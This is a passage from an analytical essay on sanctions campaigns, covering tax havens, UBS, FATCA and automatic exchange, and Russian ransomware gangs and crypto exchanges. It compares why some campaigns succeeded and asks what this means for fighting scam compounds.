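Havens could count treaties with each other toward the target of 12. In 2009 almost a third of the treaties they signed were with other havens, which did not help tax collectors. Covering every possible pair of countries would have taken about 11,000 treaties, and a haven that signed more than it had to would lose deposits to one that stopped at 12. Cambodia similarly left the grey list by meeting a target that did not address its most profitable abuse.

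The treaties were also weak because a tax office could ask only about a named person it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties in the five years to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

### From UBS to automatic exchange

American prosecutors got much further by threatening the banks themselves. In February 2009 the largest Swiss bank, UBS, admitted conspiring to defraud the United States. It paid $780 million and handed over the names and account details of some of its American customers, according to the Justice Department. Wegelin, Switzerland's oldest bank, pleaded guilty in 2013 and closed. It had no American branch but had reached the dollar system through an account at another bank, as Huione later did.

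The Justice Department then offered other Swiss banks a way to avoid prosecution. Banks that thought they had committed tax offences had to come forward by the end of 2013, disclose their cross-border business and pay a penalty. Eventually 80 of them signed agreements and paid more than $1.36 billion in total, according to the Justice Department. They also had to identify the banks that had sent money to the hidden accounts or received it when the accounts closed, so clients who had moved their money to Singapore to escape detection left a trail. Douglas O'Donnell, a commissioner at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, said his agency had expanded its investigations to other regions.

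These cases covered only Switzerland, and prosecutors had to build them bank by bank. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, applied the same pressure to banks everywhere. A foreign bank must report the balances and income of its American account holders to the US tax authorities. If it refuses, American payers must withhold 30% of certain payments to it.

Few banks would refuse to report their American clients, as a hypothetical example shows. A Luxembourg bank collects $40 million a year in interest on American bonds and earns $2 million in fees from secretive American clients. Refusing to report those clients would cost it $12 million a year, six times what they bring in. It can report them or close their accounts, and if local secrecy law forbids reporting, the bank has a strong reason to ask its government to change the law.

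*The Power Politics of International Tax Cooperation* (Hakelberg, 2014) explains how this American demand spread to Europe. Luxembourg and Austria had resisted for years the automatic reporting of foreigners' interest income to their home countries. EU rules that took effect in 2005 let them charge a tax instead, which rose to 35% by 2011. They sent three-quarters of the proceeds to the account holders' home countries without naming the account holders. They refused to go further unless Switzerland and other rivals did too. Their refusal made sense, because the more havens give up secrecy, the more business goes to the last one that keeps it. Political scientists call this the weakest-link problem.

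FATCA weakened the two countries' position. It imposed the same demand on their rivals, which left their clients with fewer places to go. It also triggered a clause in a 2011 EU directive that required a member state to give other members the same cooperation it gave a country outside the EU. Luxembourg's agreement to report to the United States therefore obliged it to do the same for France and Germany.

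In 2013 the finance ministers of the five largest EU countries announced plans for a system modelled on FATCA. The next day Luxembourg's prime minister said his country would start exchanging data in 2015, citing the "radical position of the United States". Luxembourg and Austria still delayed the revised EU rules while they waited for progress with Switzerland. Hakelberg's account rests on official documents, earlier research and two interviews, so it can't fully separate American pressure from G20 pressure at the time. But the sequence supports his emphasis on American pressure, and the G20's earlier threats had not ended secrecy in Luxembourg or Austria.

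In 2014, governments adopted a multilateral standard for the automatic exchange of bank account data. More than 100 countries, including all the major offshore centres, have agreed to it, according to *Power in International Tax Policy* (Hakelberg, 2016). Under the standard, banks identify foreign customers and send their account data to the local tax authority, which passes it to the customers' home countries every year, even if nobody suspects the customers of wrongdoing.

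In a 2019 OECD working paper, O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer estimated that automatic exchange cut foreign-owned deposits in offshore financial centres by about 22%, twice the effect that Johannesen and Zucman had found for the treaties. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) found a drop of a little over 10%, and signs that some of the money had moved to the United States.

The United States is now the largest gap in the system. It receives reports from foreign banks under FATCA but has not joined the common standard. *The redistributive impact of hypocrisy in international taxation* compares havens with other countries and finds that the American threat substantially reduced the value of foreigners' assets in havens. It calls the result strongly redistributive, because the havens lost business while the United States avoided the obligation it had imposed on them.

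The havens kept much of their business, however. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in 2023 that households still held financial wealth equal to about 10% of world GDP offshore, the same share as ten years earlier. Only about a quarter of that wealth still escaped tax, whereas most of it had before. Many clients evidently wanted an account in Zurich or Luxembourg even after the tax office knew about it.

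### Ransomware gangs and a Russian exchange

Governments have had no such success with Russia. In December 2019 the United States charged two leaders of Evil Corp, a Russian gang that had stolen more than $100 million with malicious software, and sanctioned the group. Evil Corp had also begun to lock companies' files for ransom. Under the sanctions, American victims risked a fine if they paid, which threatened the gang's income even though it operated from Russia.

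Evil Corp responded to the sanctions by releasing its ransomware under new names, including WastedLocker and Hades, to hide its identity. By 2022 some members were using LockBit, a program that many gangs rented, which made it hard for victims to know who would receive the ransom. The sanctions had the same weakness as the ban on Huione, because companies can refuse to pay only criminals they recognise.

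Britain's National Crime Agency reported in 2024 that the 2019 action had damaged the gang and forced it to change its methods. It also reported that Eduard Benderskiy, a former officer of Russia's security service and the father-in-law of the gang's leader, had used his connections to keep the Russian authorities away from the gang's senior members.

Russia did act once, in January 2022, when its police arrested alleged members of another ransomware gang, REvil, and said they had done so at the request of the United States. A month later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation collapsed. Russian courts eventually convicted several of the men of offences involving stolen payment cards and malicious software, but Russia sent none of them to the United States. The arrests suggest that Russia's rulers could have suppressed more of the gangs if they had wanted something from the United States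 in return.

The founders of Garantex, an exchange that turned criminals' cryptocurrency into ordinary money, registered it in Estonia in 2019, but most of its operations were in Russia. Estonia withdrew its licence in 2022 after regulators found failings in its controls against money laundering, according to Finance Magnates' *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions*. The United States sanctioned the exchange that April. But Russia left it alone, and it kept trading for almost three more years.

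In March 2025 the US Secret Service, working with German and Finnish authorities, seized three web domains of the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex and froze more than $26 million in cryptocurrency. Willkie's *DOJ announces the seizure of domains associated with cryptocurrency exchange Garantex* (2025) reports that the exchange had processed at least $96 billion in transactions since 2019. That is about $44 million a day over six years, so the amount frozen was less than an average day's transactions. American prosecutors also charged two executives, one of whom was arrested in India. Russia's refusal to extradite protects such executives only while they stay in Russia or another friendly country.

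Garantex employees almost immediately created a new exchange, Grinex, and moved their customers and funds to it, according to Arete's *US Sanctions Grinex Crypto Exchange*. The United States sanctioned Grinex on 14 August 2025, five months after the raid, and listed Garantex again. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on Garantex, Grinex, Executives* says the Treasury cited more than $100 million in illicit transactions linked to ransomware gangs and other cybercriminals. This is about a thousandth of Garantex's total volume. Although it includes only what investigators could trace, it suggests that much of the trade came from other customers, including Russians trying to get around sanctions on their banks. A government at war has reason to keep such a service running regardless of how much the gangs pay.

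### Why ransom payments fell

Ransom payments have fallen anyway. Chainalysis first estimated that victims paid about $814 million in 2024, 35% less than the record $1.25 billion of 2023, and later raised the 2024 figure to about $892 million. Its estimate for 2025 is about $820 million, which will probably also rise as analysts link more wallets to the gangs. The gangs claimed many more victims in 2025, so the average attack earned less.

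In February 2024 police from ten countries disrupted LockBit, then the most active ransomware operation. A few weeks later another large gang, ALPHV, disappeared with a $22 million ransom from an American health company, cheating the partner who had carried out the attack. Both events made criminals less willing to trust the big ransomware brands.

Victims also became much less willing to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with the gangs, says 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 but only about 25% did at the end of 2024. Better backups let more companies restore their own files, and many had learned that a gang may keep stolen data even after a payment. Sanctions also gave them a legal reason to refuse, but nobody has measured how much this contributed. None of these changes needed Russia's help, so they resemble Britain's and Singapore's rules for banks more than a campaign against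 a haven.

### What separated the successes from the failures

The table compares the campaigns on the points that seem to have mattered most.

| Campaign | Who faced the penalty | Where the business could go | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru, 2000–2005 | The state and every bank it licensed | Other havens, or the same bank in disguise | Nauru abolished its offshore banks; some reappeared |
| G20 treaties, 2009 | Governments that signed fewer than 12 treaties | Any haven without a treaty | Deposits moved and the total stayed level |
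| UBS and other Swiss banks, 2009–2016 | Individual banks | Other countries, with a trail for investigators | Banks disclosed accounts and paid over $2.1 billion |
| FATCA and automatic exchange, from 2010 | Any foreign bank that did not report | Mainly the United States | Over 100 countries agreed to report |
| Evil Corp and Garantex, from 2019 | The gang, the exchange and anyone who paid them | A new name | Both carried on, with some disruption |

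Switzerland depended on dollar payments, its banks faced the penalty themselves, and it was on good terms with Washington. Russia was hostile, and its criminals could manage without American banks. The two cases differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most.

Tax havens signed the 2009 treaties within days because they depended on rich countries' banks. Nearly all of them were also on good terms with the governments threatening them. Yet they gave up very little, because the treaties demanded too little and covered too few places. A few years later, the US law FATCA put much of the same pressure on the same havens and obtained account data, because a bank lost money for every year it failed to report and could not escape by moving to a rival haven.

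Hakelberg (2016) argues in *Coercion in international tax cooperation* that havens seem to cooperate only when a great power coerces them, since cooperation leaves them worse off. He argues that this power depends on the size of a country's internal market. On this view, a group of smaller states could not have achieved what Washington did, though the European Union might have. Crasnic and Hakelberg note in *Power and resistance in the global fight against tax evasion* that scholars still disagree about what a sanction threat needs to work.

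Hostility matters partly because it leaves rulers with fewer penalties they can still avoid, and the inequality compares their rents only with avoidable losses. By the time of the Garantex raid, Russia was already under the heaviest sanctions that Western governments could agree on, mainly because of the war. There was no serious prospect of lifting them in exchange for a few hackers, so the Kremlin faced almost no extra penalty for protecting the gangs. Myanmar's generals are in a similar but less extreme position, while Cambodia's rulers still have foreign business to lose.

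### Where fraud compounds differ

Tax havens depend on trust. A French depositor puts money in a Swiss bank because she expects to get it back, and the bank can move her money only if other banks accept its payments. Losing their trust would end the business, which is why a threat to a bank's dollar access could change a country's law. A scam compound sells nothing to the people it defrauds and can collect stablecoins from strangers who have never heard of the town it operates in, so blacklisting the town does not reduce the number of victims.

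Tax havens could also replace illegal business with legal business. A Luxembourg fund manager who starts reporting accounts keeps the clients who pay their taxes, and the offshore wealth figures suggest that there are many. Fraud companies have no honest clients, and although their landlords might turn the buildings back into casinos or hotels, in parts of Cambodia the fraud companies moved in because those businesses had failed. Rulers who shut down the fraud companies would therefore give up a larger share of their income than Luxembourg did, unless someone helped them replace it.

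Enforcement in Myanmar also carries a risk of violence that no tax haven faced. Luxembourg's bankers could lobby against a new law, but the Karen National Army can shoot at the officials who enforce one, and the country's generals need its soldiers.

FATCA's method suits the money that the owners and protectors have already made better. Chen Zhi's associates relied on offshore companies, so they needed reputable banks and company agents, just as tax evaders did. Governments could require such firms to report the accounts and companies of people under sanctions for fraud, including those that relatives and assistants hold for them, and could penalise firms that failed to look for them. They could also copy the Swiss programme and make a bank that closes such an account disclose where the money went.

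Finding the owners would be harder than it was under FATCA. An American client usually has an American passport, address or birthplace that a bank can check, but Hu Xiaowei used four identities. Johannesen and Zucman found that almost a quarter of deposits in havens belonged on paper to residents of other havens, mostly because the real owners used sham companies. A bank that checks only the name on an account would miss many of the people it must report.
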